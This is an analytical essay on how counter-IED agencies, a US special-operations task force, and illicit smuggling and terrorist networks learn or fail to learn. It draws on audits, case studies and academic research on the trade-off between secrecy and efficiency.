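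Later audits found both duplication and some signs of improvement. According to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012), different parts of the Pentagon had spent about $104 million developing six systems that used bursts of energy to neutralize bombs. They had not worked together, so some of that effort may have been redundant. Another GAO audit, reported by the Center for Public Integrity, found that the Pentagon had poor records of more than 1,300 separate projects against homemade bombs. The Pentagon's inspector general then reviewed 95 projects that JIEDDO's successor had continued or ended between 2012 and 2015. Eight lacked proper assessments, partly because units in the field had not supplied enough data, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016). The two reviews applied different tests, so the lower proportion of failures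 is only weak evidence that the organization had improved.

Casualty figures cannot show whether JIEDDO was winning. Bomb attacks in Iraq declined after June 2007, but much else about the war was changing then. In Afghanistan, homemade bombs killed 368 coalition troops in 2010, by far the most in any year of the war to that point, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press article *Pentagon has little success fighting IEDs despite billions spent*. But the United States had moved forces from Iraq to Afghanistan, so more soldiers were exposed to bombs there.

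### What agencies keep

JIEDDO's record also shows how an agency can retain lessons that a small crew would lose. Early in the Iraq war, many American troops deployed without adequate training in recognizing and avoiding homemade bombs. By 2008 almost all of them received some training, so a recruit could benefit from the experience of soldiers who had left the army or died.

Agencies can also employ specialists who do one job repeatedly. In GAO's sample, the offices that normally buy military equipment delivered urgent projects in a median of 11 months, compared with 15.5 months for laboratories and engineering centres. The purchasing offices already knew how to plan tests, arrange contracts and organize training and transport. They also had more flexible budgets, so experience was only part of their advantage.

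An agency usually survives its failures, which gives it time to correct them. The US Government Accountability Office criticized the management of JIEDDO, the Pentagon's organization for countering improvised bombs, every year from 2007 to 2010, and in January 2012 JIEDDO issued a new strategic plan with 230 measures of progress.

Even so, agencies do not automatically retain what they learn. When GAO asked for the files on 30 JIEDDO projects, officials could not locate five of the folders. GAO reported that staff valued routine record-keeping less than getting equipment out quickly. JIEDDO tried and abandoned at least three systems for tracking the Pentagon's work against homemade bombs. It relied heavily on contractors, and its own employees were unsure how long the organization would exist. One person staffed its internal review office for more than a year, and after that person left,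 the office was empty for about two months.

Successful projects also needed continued funding. JIEDDO was supposed to hand its projects over to the military services, but GAO told Congress in 2009 that the handover timetable did not fit the Pentagon's regular budget cycle. An agency in this position can lose a method that works because no department has included it in the next year's budget.

### McChrystal's task force in Iraq

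General Stanley McChrystal took command of Task Force 714, the US counterterrorism force in Iraq, in 2003. The unit came from a force built for hostage rescue and other rare, precise operations. It first hunted former members of Saddam Hussein's government, but its main opponent became al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had its own financiers, bomb workshops and media offices. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz 2018) describes how the task force changed, drawing mainly on interviews with the officers who led it.

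McChrystal told Shultz that the task force first tried to do more of what it already did well. Its raids usually succeeded, but there were too few of them to weaken the opponent. By the autumn of 2004, its leaders had concluded that they should judge success by whether they were winning against al-Qaeda in Iraq, not only by whether they had captured or killed their targets. This was closer to double-loop learning than a new raiding technique would have been, because it changed the assumption behind the task force's choice of operations.

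The task force then joined with several intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Together they identified a target, located it, and captured or killed the people there. They then examined whatever the raid had produced, including what prisoners said under interrogation, and passed the results to everyone who could use them, so one raid could supply the target for the next. Senior commanders also let subordinates make decisions that had previously needed approval. These changes shortened the time between a report and a response, and a raid did not need a new budget or a court case.

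The task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, according to Shultz, who apparently relied on McChrystal and not on an independent count. If the figures are right, the task force went from about one raid every other night to almost ten a night. This is strong evidence that it learned to raid more often, but it doesn't show how much each raid achieved.

Violence rose and then fell steeply while the number of raids stayed mostly steady. The Pentagon recorded more than 1,400 serious incidents a week in September 2006, nearly 1,800 at the peak in the summer of 2007, and fewer than 200 by the end of 2009. According to Shultz, the task force carried out about 300 raids a month through most of this period. The raids may have taken time to reduce violence. McChrystal says that by the end of 2006 his team commanders could already sense al-Qaeda in Iraq weakening, even though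 violence was still growing.

But the United States also sent 30,000 more troops in 2007 and adopted a new strategy of holding the areas it had cleared, and Sunni tribesmen turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq in what became known as the Awakening. In Anbar province, where US Marines had begun working with the tribes in 2006, attacks fell from 450 in the first week of January 2007 to fewer than 100 a week by July, while the national total was near its peak. Shultz quotes another study's estimate that, without the Awakening, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra troops left.

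The number of raids was also an ambiguous measure of progress. In 2006 the commanders took an increase in raids as a sign of progress. In 2009 the task force was down to two or three raids a night, and they saw this as progress too, because al-Qaeda in Iraq was doing less. Raid totals don't show how often soldiers broke into the wrong house, or whether a raid turned the neighbours against them.

Admiral William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and later successor, described a better measure. After damaging a bomb-making unit, the task force watched how far its output fell and how long it took to recover, and then attacked again. The task force was thus estimating recovery time so that it could strike before the unit regained its strength. Shultz does not publish those estimates, so outsiders cannot check them. McChrystal also admitted that nobody could say precisely what share of the group's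 middle managers the task force had removed, because nobody knew how many there were.

By 2010 al-Qaeda in Iraq was close to collapse, and Iraqi and American forces killed or captured 26 insurgent leaders that year. The survivors chose a new leader and rebuilt. They recruited some of the tribesmen who had fought them, after the Iraqi government failed to give most of those men the jobs it had planned. American forces left at the end of 2011, and the group later seized Mosul as the Islamic State. The task force had learned to dismantle networks quickly, but it could not resolve the political conflict that supplied them with recruits. McChrystal said that the group could return unless someone dealt with the causes of the war.

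### Whether hierarchy itself prevents learning

Task Force 714 became faster while keeping its chain of command. The US Army officer John Nagl provides a broader test of whether hierarchy prevents learning. He compares the British army in Malaya, where it fought communist guerrillas from 1948, with the American army in Vietnam. According to FPRI's *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife*, a research institute's summary of Nagl's book of that name, the British learned to fight guerrillas, while the Americans kept treating Vietnam as a conventional war. Both armies had ranks, formal orders and a chain of command, so if hierarchy alone prevented learning, the British should not have adapted either.

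Nagl attributes the difference to organizational culture. The British army's long service as a colonial police force made it quicker to learn and apply the lessons of fighting an insurgency. If Nagl is right, learning depends on which lessons an organization's members are ready to accept, and a flatter structure alone would not have changed that.

The comparison is stronger evidence against a simple claim about hierarchy than for the one about culture. The guerrillas in Malaya drew most of their support from an ethnic minority and had little help from abroad, while those in Vietnam had the support of a neighbouring state and its regular army. An American army that learned as quickly as the British did in Malaya might still have lost. The reasoning can also become circular if an army's victory is taken as proof that it learned, and its learning is then used to explain the victory. To avoid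 this, evidence of changed training or tactics would have to date from before the outcome was clear.

### Does it take a network to fight a network?

Task Force 714 got faster when analysts from different agencies worked directly with the soldiers who carried out the raids, and when people at lower levels could act on what they learned. Writers on networks recommend both practices, but the task force was still a military unit whose commanders had the authority to reorganize it.

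JIEDDO had the opposite problem. It was supposed to lead the Pentagon's work against homemade bombs, but the services and other organizations ran their own projects, and JIEDDO could not make them cooperate. One of its databases was incomplete because the Pentagon did not require everyone to contribute to it. The argument over who would pay for communications equipment likewise lasted 131 days because nobody with enough authority stepped in. These offices all formally answered to the Secretary of Defense, but they often behaved like a network, with nobody to settle their disputes, which slowed them down.

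Giving senior officials more authority seems to have helped. In November 2009 the Pentagon created a group of senior officials to oversee urgent projects against homemade bombs, and the group later took on all joint urgent requests. The median wait for funding fell from eight months for projects approved in 2008 to one month for those approved in 2010, and Pentagon officials gave the group some of the credit. Part of the improvement may have come earlier, because the median wait for projects approved in 2009 was already down to three months. Delivery times improved less steadily. The median time to first delivery, including estimates for unfinished projects, was 22 months for projects approved in 2008, 12 for those approved in 2009 and 17 for those approved in 2010.

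The slogan is therefore good advice if it means that people who hold different pieces of information should be able to talk directly and act on what they hear, but not if it means that an agency should do without anyone who can settle a dispute or order a change. Terrorist groups themselves have suffered from lacking such authority. *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024) draws on letters from Osama bin Laden's compound about the American drone campaign in Pakistan. It argues that terrorist leaders can work out how to evade surveillance, but that their operatives resist the precautions and leaders of decentralized groups struggle to enforce them. A customs service may be slow to decide, but it can order its inspectors to measure containers and check that they have.

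## What secrecy and loose structure cost a network

An illicit network usually has no central authority to give its members orders, and secrecy often keeps them from telling one another what they have found out. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones base much of their case against the view that such networks learn quickly on these two handicaps. They accept that secrecy also hinders hierarchies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency. But a hierarchy has reliable ways to check whether a report is genuine and to control who sees it, which a loose network lacks.

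They conclude that a network cannot have all its claimed advantages at once. Open communication helps members learn, but it also helps the police find them. Recruiting people whom nobody knows well makes a network larger but less safe. A loose structure may help a network survive, but it makes acting together harder for its members.

### How secrecy interrupts learning

Suppose five smuggling cells use the same kind of false wall and know nothing about one another. After customs officers discover the wall in one cell's container, the other four keep using it until they lose containers of their own. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, Kenney found that separate drug-trafficking cells often learned only from their own experience. Kenney still thinks networks learn better than bureaucracies, so his disagreement with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones is about how much the finding matters.

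Secrecy also makes it harder to work out what went wrong. If three cells lose containers in the same month and all three used the same shipping agent, the agent is an obvious suspect. A cell that knows only about its own container has no more reason to suspect him than the driver or the welder. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) reports that a group is more likely to interpret information correctly if it shares it widely.

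A secret network has no directory of who knows what, so a member who needs information has to ask his contacts, who ask theirs, until someone has the answer or they give up. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite Gnutella, a file-sharing system without a central index, whose searches were often far less efficient than those of systems like Napster, which had one. Warnings are also hard to pass on. If each person in a ten-person chain passes on a warning nine times out of ten, it gets from one end to the other about 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). With a hub, the warning needs two steps and arrives 81 percent of the time, but the person at the hub then knows everyone.

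Secrecy did a different kind of harm to the militants who assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar al-Sadat in October 1981. They belonged to a loose coalition of groups that disagreed about whether to strike. To avoid dissent and leaks, the plotters told many local leaders about the plan very late, some only hours beforehand. The plot succeeded, but those leaders had no time to prepare for the arrests that followed. The government crushed the uprising within days and put more than 300 members of the network on trial.

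Poor communication can also divide cells that are on good terms. In October 1970 one cell of the Quebec Liberation Front, a separatist movement, kidnapped a British diplomat. A friendly cell, apparently not well informed about the plan, kidnapped Quebec's labour minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell announced that the movement would release both hostages if the authorities met two of its demands, while the second insisted on all of them. Neither could overrule the other. Laporte's captors killed him, and the movement lost its popular support.

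Members of secret networks also lack outside information because they tend to recruit people they already know. In one sample of Italy's Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, 70 percent of recruits had at least one friend in the organization. In a sample of Islamist militants, at least 75 percent had earlier family or friendship ties. Economists value weak ties because acquaintances often know things that close friends don't. A network of relatives has fewer such sources, and it has trouble dropping a relative who performs badly. This weakens the claim that illicit networks can easily replace their links.

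### Eleven seizures in Montreal

For two years in the mid-1990s, police investigated a network that imported hashish and cocaine through Montreal. They seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) uses transcripts of intercepted communications to reconstruct how the network changed. Police usually arrest people when they seize drugs, so researchers can rarely see how the same traffickers respond to one loss after another.

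Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones write that after a seizure, the traffickers tended to blame each other and worry about their reputations instead of working out how to avoid the next one. Those involved in failed shipments grew more reckless as they tried to make up for the losses and get back into favour. A trafficker who depends on his reputation may feel he has to deliver something quickly, even if he doesn't know why the last load failed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones think a more secure place in a formal organization might have prevented some of this, though they concede that the threat of punishment could make members of a hierarchy reckless too.

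It was reasonable for the traffickers to suspect a thief or an informer when loads disappeared and nobody went to prison, but the police were listening to their calls. To discover this, the traffickers would have had to compare what they knew, and they would probably have done so by telephone. They could not easily have stopped using phones either. A former trafficker quoted by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones says that smugglers have to make thousands of calls, and that sophisticated codes soon cause disastrous misunderstandings.

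Morselli and Petit found that under pressure the network became less centralized, and that different people were critical to it at different times. They suggest that this flexibility, which other researchers usually treat as a source of resilience, may have made the network's eventual fall worse. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones say that the seizures prompted no sustained attempt to learn. Both findings could be right, because changing partners does not help much if the police are listening to the new partners too. Each new contact may even have given the police another suspect.

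The case is weaker evidence against flat networks in particular. *A Synthetic Network Generator for Covert Network Analytics* (2020) identifies a boss and three managers in the Montreal network and describes it as putting efficiency first. The paper also finds a fundamentally different structure in Ciel, another network that brought hashish to Montreal. The first network was also fairly large. *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (2021) puts it at 110 people, and Morselli and Giguere (2006), in *Legitimate Strengths in Criminal Networks*, count 82 traffickers, who had help from people with mainly lawful occupations. Generalizing from this network to a chain of small, separate cells would be risky.

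Morselli (2009), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug-Importation Network*, also could not determine who paid for the lost drugs, because the intercepted conversations were too ambiguous to show how the participants divided the losses. He adds that his estimates of the total losses are too high because he had to use wholesale prices. A trafficker who has lost his own money may take risks to recover it, whatever his colleagues think of him, and that motive would have little to do with networks.

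### A remedy that nobody could order

The German anarchists of the early 1880s understood their problem better than the Montreal traffickers did. By then the Berlin police had thoroughly infiltrated them. The anarchists smuggled their banned journal, *Freiheit*, to subscribers on the continent, but nobody organized the smuggling, and the police often arrested the couriers. Viktor Dave, an anarchist in London, proposed giving the work to a small commission of people the others knew and trusted. Rival leaders on the continent objected that a distribution centre in London would make the movement more vulnerable. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, no one was in overall charge, so no one made a decision, and the infiltration and arrests continued.

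Dave's rivals had a reasonable objection, since one informer on the commission could have betrayed the whole route. A leader with the power to decide might have chosen a bad plan, but he could have tried it, counted the arrests and changed the plan if they did not fall. Without such a leader, the anarchists gathered, interpreted and discussed information about the failure but never applied what they had learned.

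In Italy in the 1970s, several left-wing groups gave their local leaders wide autonomy, and some of these leaders recruited whole groups of supporters without background checks. The state infiltrated many of the groups. The Red Brigades responded by adding hierarchy and controlling recruitment more strictly. In Kenney's account, Colombian traffickers responded to police pressure in nearly the opposite way, by forming smaller, flatter groups. Both responses may have been sensible, because the Italians had suffered from careless recruitment and the Colombians from conspicuous leaders.

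### Sharing information and keeping control

Criminologists call the choice between coordination and concealment the efficiency/security trade-off. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, credit Morselli, Giguère and Petit with formally stating it in 2007. Researchers have often illustrated it by comparing smugglers with terrorists. A smuggling group has to make regular deliveries, so its members must talk often, while a terrorist cell may prepare for months for a single attack and can keep quiet. Manzi and Calderoni note that the evidence does not consistently support such a sharp division.

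A simple calculation shows when sharing lessons might be worth the risk. Suppose *n* cells use the same methods. If they don't share lessons, each cell loses a cargo, worth *c*, before it learns that the police have discovered a method. If they do, only the first cell loses one, so sharing saves (*n* − 1)*c* each time. But a captured member can then betray the other *n* − 1 cells, each worth *x*. If the police discover *m* methods in a year and *t* captured members inform on the others, sharing saves *m*(*n* − 1)*c* and costs *t*(*n* − 1)*x*, so it is worthwhile when *mc* is greater than *tx*. This calculation is crude because it ignores the possibility that a network that loses all its cells at once may never recover, which is a strong reason for caution even when betrayals are rare.

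On these terms, the Montreal traffickers had little to lose by sharing information for most of the investigation, because the police were not arresting anyone, but the traffickers could not have known that. An illicit network has to choose its precautions before it knows how aggressively the police will pursue it, and by the time it finds out, it may be too late to change them.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, build an economic model of the same trade-off. They assume that spreading information through a criminal organization makes cooperation easier but exposes the organization to the police. In their model, this trade-off can explain both hierarchies and separate cells, and the best structure for the criminals also depends on how the police look for them.

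Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off in a computer simulation based on a police investigation of a drug trafficking group in Naples. They compared "secure" groups, which limited recruitment and contact, with "efficient" groups, which accepted more exposure in return for more business. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, over a simulated five years. In one set of runs, every group suffered a single police operation of the same size. These were the percentages of groups still active at the end:

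| Share of members arrested | Secure groups surviving | Efficient groups surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | 49.1% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| 40% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 12.4% | 10.4% |

Secrecy gave a slight advantage only when the police arrested most of the group. But a secret group might also attract less attention. In a second set of runs, Manzi and Calderoni scheduled an average of about one major police operation for each secure group and 2.5 for each efficient group. Secure groups then survived more often at every level of arrests except the lowest. The researchers chose the number of operations in advance, so these runs show what happens if secrecy keeps the police away, but they don't measure how well it does that. The simulation is also better evidence about money than about learning, since about 97 percent of the groups that collapsed could no longer cover their costs,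 often after arrests had weakened them.

A drug network in Italy seems to have become more cautious after police arrested one of its main traffickers in June 2009. Police kept monitoring his associates for another year. The associates relied more on intermediaries and at first completed far fewer shipments. Without his transport company, they began to move drugs by car. *The Game is the Game* (2025), a study of the same network, reports that members' roles shifted around the time of the arrest but cannot clearly attribute the shifts to the police. If the arrest did cause these changes, the network found a new way to move drugs, but its extra caution reduced its business for months.

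Jacob Shapiro's *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) describes a related trade-off between security and control. Leaders of terrorist groups and their operatives often want different things. An operative may choose a target that the leaders think will lose them public support, or spend the group's money on himself. To prevent this, leaders need reports, accounts and regular contact, which the police can intercept or seize. The Cali leader Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela took that risk by making constant telephone calls.

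Control also matters for learning, because members may ignore a precaution that nobody enforces. According to one writer whom Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite, Osama bin Laden realized in 2001 that the Americans were listening to his satellite phone, and used this to mislead them. But militants elsewhere in his movement kept using phones that the police could easily monitor. In 2004 the authorities in London tapped more than 100 lines while investigating one bomb plot.

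### Groups with a stronger centre

Case studies suggest that a group can innovate with or without a strong central authority. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction Volume II* (Jackson, Baker and colleagues, 2005) describes five groups with very different structures, ranging from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that sought chemical and biological weapons, to the loosely connected radical environmentalists. Because RAND picked groups known for innovation, the study cannot show which structure most often produces good learners.

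The Provisional IRA moved towards small, separate cells in the late 1970s but kept central departments, including its engineers. Through these departments, a cell could learn from other cells without knowing who their members were. This arrangement reduces the conflict between secrecy and learning, but it makes the central departments valuable targets.

At the time of the RAND study, Hizballah, the Lebanese movement, also had the advantages of territory, seats in parliament and support from Iran. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones list it among several successful organizations that taught their members in training camps, where experts can correct mistakes that a manual cannot. Such camps need safe territory. If a group with safe territory learns well, the territory may deserve more of the credit than the group's central structure, which the territory also makes possible.

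Aum Shinrikyo had a single dominant leader, Shoko Asahara, and operated openly as a religious organization while it worked on weapons in secret. It could assign money and scientifically trained members to the work, which separate cells would have struggled to do. Yet its attempts to spread biological agents failed. The cult killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and the police arrested Asahara less than two months later. Central direction allowed the cult to sustain a long project, but it did not ensure success or protect the leadership.

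Some comparisons within a single country favour centralized groups. West Germany's left-wing terrorists in the 1970s generally had professional management and a clear division of labour, and rarely betrayed one another under interrogation. The right-wing networks were scattered, and their members often came and went. Police routinely infiltrated these networks, and captured members frequently informed on their associates. But the left-wing groups had also formed in universities, where members met face to face, so friendship may explain their loyalty just as well as hierarchy does.

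The Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah fits the argument less well. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe it as highly centralized until its leader, Abdullah Sungkar, died in 1999, after which it split. The group was already looser by Christmas Eve 2000, yet its bombs became more reliable after the failures that day. The militant minority that carried out the attacks may have been close-knit, and it needed to teach only its own members.

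### Al-Qaeda before and after 2001

When al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, it was more a hierarchy than a network at the top. Bin Laden led a central staff with a council and specialized committees. Members and associated groups submitted proposals for major operations, and the council chose a few to support with money, training and tactical help. The training camps let the leaders evaluate recruits and pick the best. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that al-Qaeda's most successful operations depended on this hierarchy. The American invasion of Afghanistan then scattered the organization, and affiliated groups began to act without central approval.

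The consequences for learning were visible in several cells. Militants who attacked Casablanca in 2003 had trained on weekend camping trips, and only one of their bombs caused mass casualties. In the group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, only one member had attended a training camp or had experience of a terrorist campaign. Three of the group's 13 bombs failed to explode, and information from one of them led police to make arrests within days. Still, the Madrid bombs killed more than 190 people, which shows that a group can do enormous harm in one attack even if it makes serious mistakes and never gets a chance to correct them.

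Two other failures that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite don't fit the argument, because they happened while al-Qaeda still had its Afghan base. One was the 1999 plot against Los Angeles airport. The other was an attempt in 2000 to attack an American warship in Aden with a boat that began to sink under the weight of its explosives. In October 2000 al-Qaeda attacked another American warship, the USS *Cole*, in the same port and killed 17 sailors. The second attack is better evidence for their view than the first, because a centralized group had corrected a mistake in less than a year.

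Although central leadership helped al-Qaeda carry out plans, it did not give the organization good strategic judgement either. Its leaders seem to have made little effort before September 2001 to anticipate the American response or to move important assets such as the training camps. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones suggest that secrecy had cut members off from wider sources of information, and expect decentralization to make this worse. But the leaders made this mistake when the organization was at its most hierarchical.

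By 2008 experts disagreed about how far al-Qaeda had decentralized. Some thought it had ceased to exist as an organization, while others believed its leaders still planned operations from the Afghan–Pakistani border. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe the London bombers of July 2005 as acting autonomously but concede that the bombers received some support from al-Qaeda's network in Pakistan, where their leader had trained. To the extent that al-Qaeda's leaders helped, the attack's success is evidence for the value of central leadership rather than of independent cells.

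The article predicted that al-Qaeda would become more fragile and divided, and would struggle to mount complex attacks unless it centralized again. Much of this happened. In the two decades after the 2001 attacks, al-Qaeda carried out nothing on that scale in the West. Its Yemeni branch tried and failed to bomb an airliner in 2009 and cargo aircraft in 2010. In 2014 al-Qaeda's leaders disowned their former Iraqi branch, which became the Islamic State, and in 2016 their Syrian branch broke away.

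The article was less accurate in predicting that losing a stable base might make it harder to attract recruits. Al-Qaeda's affiliates in Somalia and the Sahel grew into large insurgencies, and a 2017 truck bomb in Mogadishu, which the authorities blamed on the Somali affiliate, killed more than 500 people. These groups held territory and had their own commanders, so each was fairly centralized even though the wider movement was not. The Islamic State planned its November 2015 attacks in Paris, which killed 130 people, from territory it ruled in Syria. It later lost that territory, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones would have expected of an organization that had become easier to find.

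Al-Qaeda's history does not isolate the effect of structure. After 2001 the network became looser, but it also faced drone strikes, better airport security and far more attention from intelligence agencies. A strict hierarchy under the same pressure might have done worse. Separating the two causes would require comparing groups that faced similar pressure but had different structures.

### What the failures can prove

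Defenders of compartmentation can reply that a network does not need every cell to learn, as long as some cells survive each round of arrests. The survivors may also be using different methods, since cells that cannot copy one another are likely to keep some variety. If a network instead shares its best method with everyone, the police can stop all its shipments by discovering that one method. Slow learning may therefore be acceptable for an organization that mainly wants to stay in business, but it is a greater drawback for one that wants to carry out a large operation, which requires cells to work together.

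A second objection concerns the choice of cases. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent networks because well-known and relatively successful groups should be the most likely to show the advantages of the form. This is a fair test for terrorists, who become famous through their attacks, but smugglers often become known because the police caught them. Researchers can study the Montreal traffickers' mistakes in detail because the police recorded their conversations. A network that had noticed the surveillance and changed its habits would have left fewer transcripts. The article also describes failures without counting how often networks and hierarchies fail under similar pressure.

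The survival of drug trafficking and terrorism is weak evidence that networks learn faster than enforcement agencies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones point out that these problems could persist even if networks were no better than the bureaucracies pursuing them. A trade can outlast its traffickers if others replace them, and police forces persist mainly because governments keep paying for them. The arrest of a whole network is equally weak evidence that the police learned faster. In Montreal, the police could hear what the traffickers were saying, so they may have had little to learn.

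## What is lost when members are caught or killed

When the police arrest a member of an illicit network, the network loses that person's labor and knowledge. It can often replace the labor quickly, as the couriers competing for each trip out of Colombia showed. The knowledge is harder to replace if the member had taught nobody, had written nothing down, or knew things that writing cannot convey. A network can therefore keep the same number of members for years while losing experience.

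The fullest evidence on this comes from Kenney's 2008 report for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. He interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including its North African enclave of Ceuta, and used court records from Britain, Spain and the United States.

### What the interviews found

Most of the changes people described to Kenney were single-loop, such as new phones, code words, meeting places and targets. After barriers limited the deaths from a truck bomb at the Australian embassy in Jakarta in 2004, Jemaah Islamiyah attacked restaurants in Bali with backpack bombs the following year. An American intelligence official said militants settle on a plan and then build their skills around it.

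Some members of a group could also apply a lesson while others did not. Allekama Lamari, an Algerian veteran who took part in the 2004 Madrid train bombings, had learned from an earlier court case that the police could trace mobile phones. According to a Spanish police officer, he rarely used one. The authorities took four months after his death to identify him as one of the bombers. Two of the group's leaders also reportedly switched off their phones around the time of the bombings to avoid being tracked. But other members kept using theirs after the attack, and the police found them through those phones.

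The interviews have limits as evidence. Kenney classed only six of the British interviewees as active or former militants, and he lists none in Spain, so most of what he heard about learning came from officials. Officials who want larger budgets have a reason to exaggerate their opponents' skill, but these officials mostly downplayed it, which makes them more believable. However, they knew most about the people they had caught, a bias Kenney tried to correct by including attacks that had succeeded. Some also compared these people with the Provisional IRA (PIRA), whose abilities may have been exaggerated in later accounts.

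The militants may also have learned little because Islamists in Europe attempted so few attacks. Europol, the European police agency, reported 498 failed, foiled and completed terrorist attacks in nine European countries in 2006. Separatists were responsible for 424 of them and Islamists for one. In 2007 the totals were 517 for separatists and four for Islamists. Kenney cites these figures to keep the threat in proportion rather than to explain learning. Separatists had far more attempts to learn from, although most were arson attacks, which would have taught them little about more complicated operations.

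### Mistakes and lost experience in Madrid and London

The Madrid bombers intended to carry out a series of attacks. Shortly before the first, the police stopped one of the organizers, Jamal Ahmidan, for speeding as he returned from a trip to get explosives. He was driving a stolen car and carrying a false passport, but the officer let him go with a fine. The police made their first arrests after tracing a phone card in an unexploded bomb to Jamal Zougam. After his arrest, other members kept using phones and cards he had supplied. Three weeks after the bombings, several members blew themselves up when the police surrounded them in a flat in Leganés, near Madrid.

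Ahmidan tried to follow the investigation by reading several newspapers online a week after the bombings, and one article reported arrests connected with the explosives. Kenney thinks this may have helped the group avoid capture for another two weeks. The bombers gathered information but didn't make the most important change. Ahmidan and another leader had also stayed away from the trains during the attack. This preserved their experience for the next operation, but that experience was lost at Leganés.

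The explosion there also destroyed evidence of how the group had learned to make its bombs. Different writers credit a former Egyptian army officer, the former miner who supplied the explosives, and Lamari. Kenney could not settle the question. A later cell trying to learn why some of the bombs failed would have had the same difficulty, because it could not ask the people who built them.

In London in July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people and themselves. The same men had scouted the targets and assembled the bombs, and Kenney knew of no bomb maker who survived. Nobody could ask them afterwards about any better methods they might have discovered. A group that keeps its bomb makers away from a suicide attack loses only the attackers. Compartmentation usually slows learning, but in this case it can help preserve knowledge.

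The London bombers also travelled together, passed in front of security cameras and carried identity papers. Kenney considers this poor practice because it exposed the plot before the attack and helped investigators afterwards. But men who expected to die that morning had little reason to worry about the investigation, and Kenney accepts that they may have wanted people to know who they were. Carrying identity papers was a mistake only if someone else in the network needed to stay hidden, so it is weak evidence that the bombers were bad at learning.

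Religious belief may also have reduced the incentive to learn. A former leader of al-Muhajiroun, a radical Islamist group in Britain, told Kenney that precautions could not keep him out of prison if God had destined him for it. Yet the group's leaders still adapted when an easy change would keep the movement going. When the government threatened to ban the group, they disbanded it and started others under new names.

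*How Terrorists Learn* (2009), the National Institute of Justice's summary of an interview with Kenney, concludes from these mistakes that skilled and well-equipped officers will be largely successful in countering large-scale attacks. The two bombings do not support that much confidence, because most of the mistakes helped the police only after people had died. Madrid shows more clearly that terrorists' mistakes can prevent a second attack.

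### Why a few specialists matter so much

An operation often needs several skills, and the scarcest of them limits what a network can do. Suppose a network has fifty members, twenty of whom can drive and two of whom can build bombs. If the police arrest ten members at random, the chance of catching both bomb makers is less than 4 percent (10/50 × 9/49), and the network will probably lose some drivers and carry on. If the police instead identify and arrest only the two bomb makers, the other 48 members cannot build a bomb until one of them learns how. If training takes a week for a driver and two years for a bomb maker, the network recovers from the random arrests in a week and from the targeted arrests in two years.

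When a network loses a specialist, it also loses someone who could train others. If one bomb maker remains, he has to divide his time between building bombs and training a replacement. Training several people in advance would protect the network, but each of them would know the specialist and could betray him. PIRA lost its missile research when one engineer was arrested, but it kept improving its mortars after losing another.

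Histories of terrorism often credit new methods to individuals. *How al-Qaida gets its ideas*, a commentary on the website of the Australian broadcaster SBS, describes Wadie Haddad as critical to the adoption of airline hijacking by the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. It gives Ahmed Jibril a central role in a breakaway group's use of motorized hang-gliders. Lawfare's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation* names Osama bin Laden's leadership as a prominent influence on the September 2001 attacks, but finds that ideas and pressure also came from other levels. Such accounts may exaggerate how much depended on one person, because they trace an innovation back to its author and seldom cover whether others in the group could have done the same.

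The effect of removing specialists would be a better test. After the United States invaded Afghanistan, al-Qaeda lost several commanders who planned operations abroad and then went years without a successful attack in the West, according to Gartenstein-Ross and Barr's *How Al-Qaeda Works*. That would be expected if the commanders were hard to replace, but closer surveillance and the loss of the camps could also explain it. In 2006 al-Qaeda prepared a credible plot against airliners, which suggests that it had recovered much of the skill.

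Sometimes a network finds replacements who already have the skills it needs. Al-Qaeda first chose Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar as pilots for the 2001 attacks. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but one barely spoke English and the other spoke none, and they needed help even to rent a flat in California. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years. The case illustrates Kenney's point that mētis is tied to a place. It also shows that the most experienced members are not always the hardest to replace. Arresting an obscure member who knows how to live unnoticed may therefore disrupt a network more than arresting a famous fighter.

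### What manuals and camps preserve

A network has four obvious ways to keep knowledge it would otherwise lose with its members, and each preserves something different. It can write manuals, run training camps, use veterans as teachers, and stay in touch with members in prison.

Manuals preserve techne, or technical knowledge, well. Kenney (2010) argues in *Beyond the Internet* that online material lets militants share substantial technical knowledge, along with religious and political ideas, but is not much use for passing on mētis, the practical skill gained from experience. The Madrid bombers reportedly downloaded a manual that included advice on using mobile phones without attracting surveillance, but the police still caught them through their phones. The advice may have been bad, or only some of the bombers may have followed it, but either way the manual did not protect the group. A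 manual is also useful only to a competent reader, whereas a computer program can carry out the method itself.

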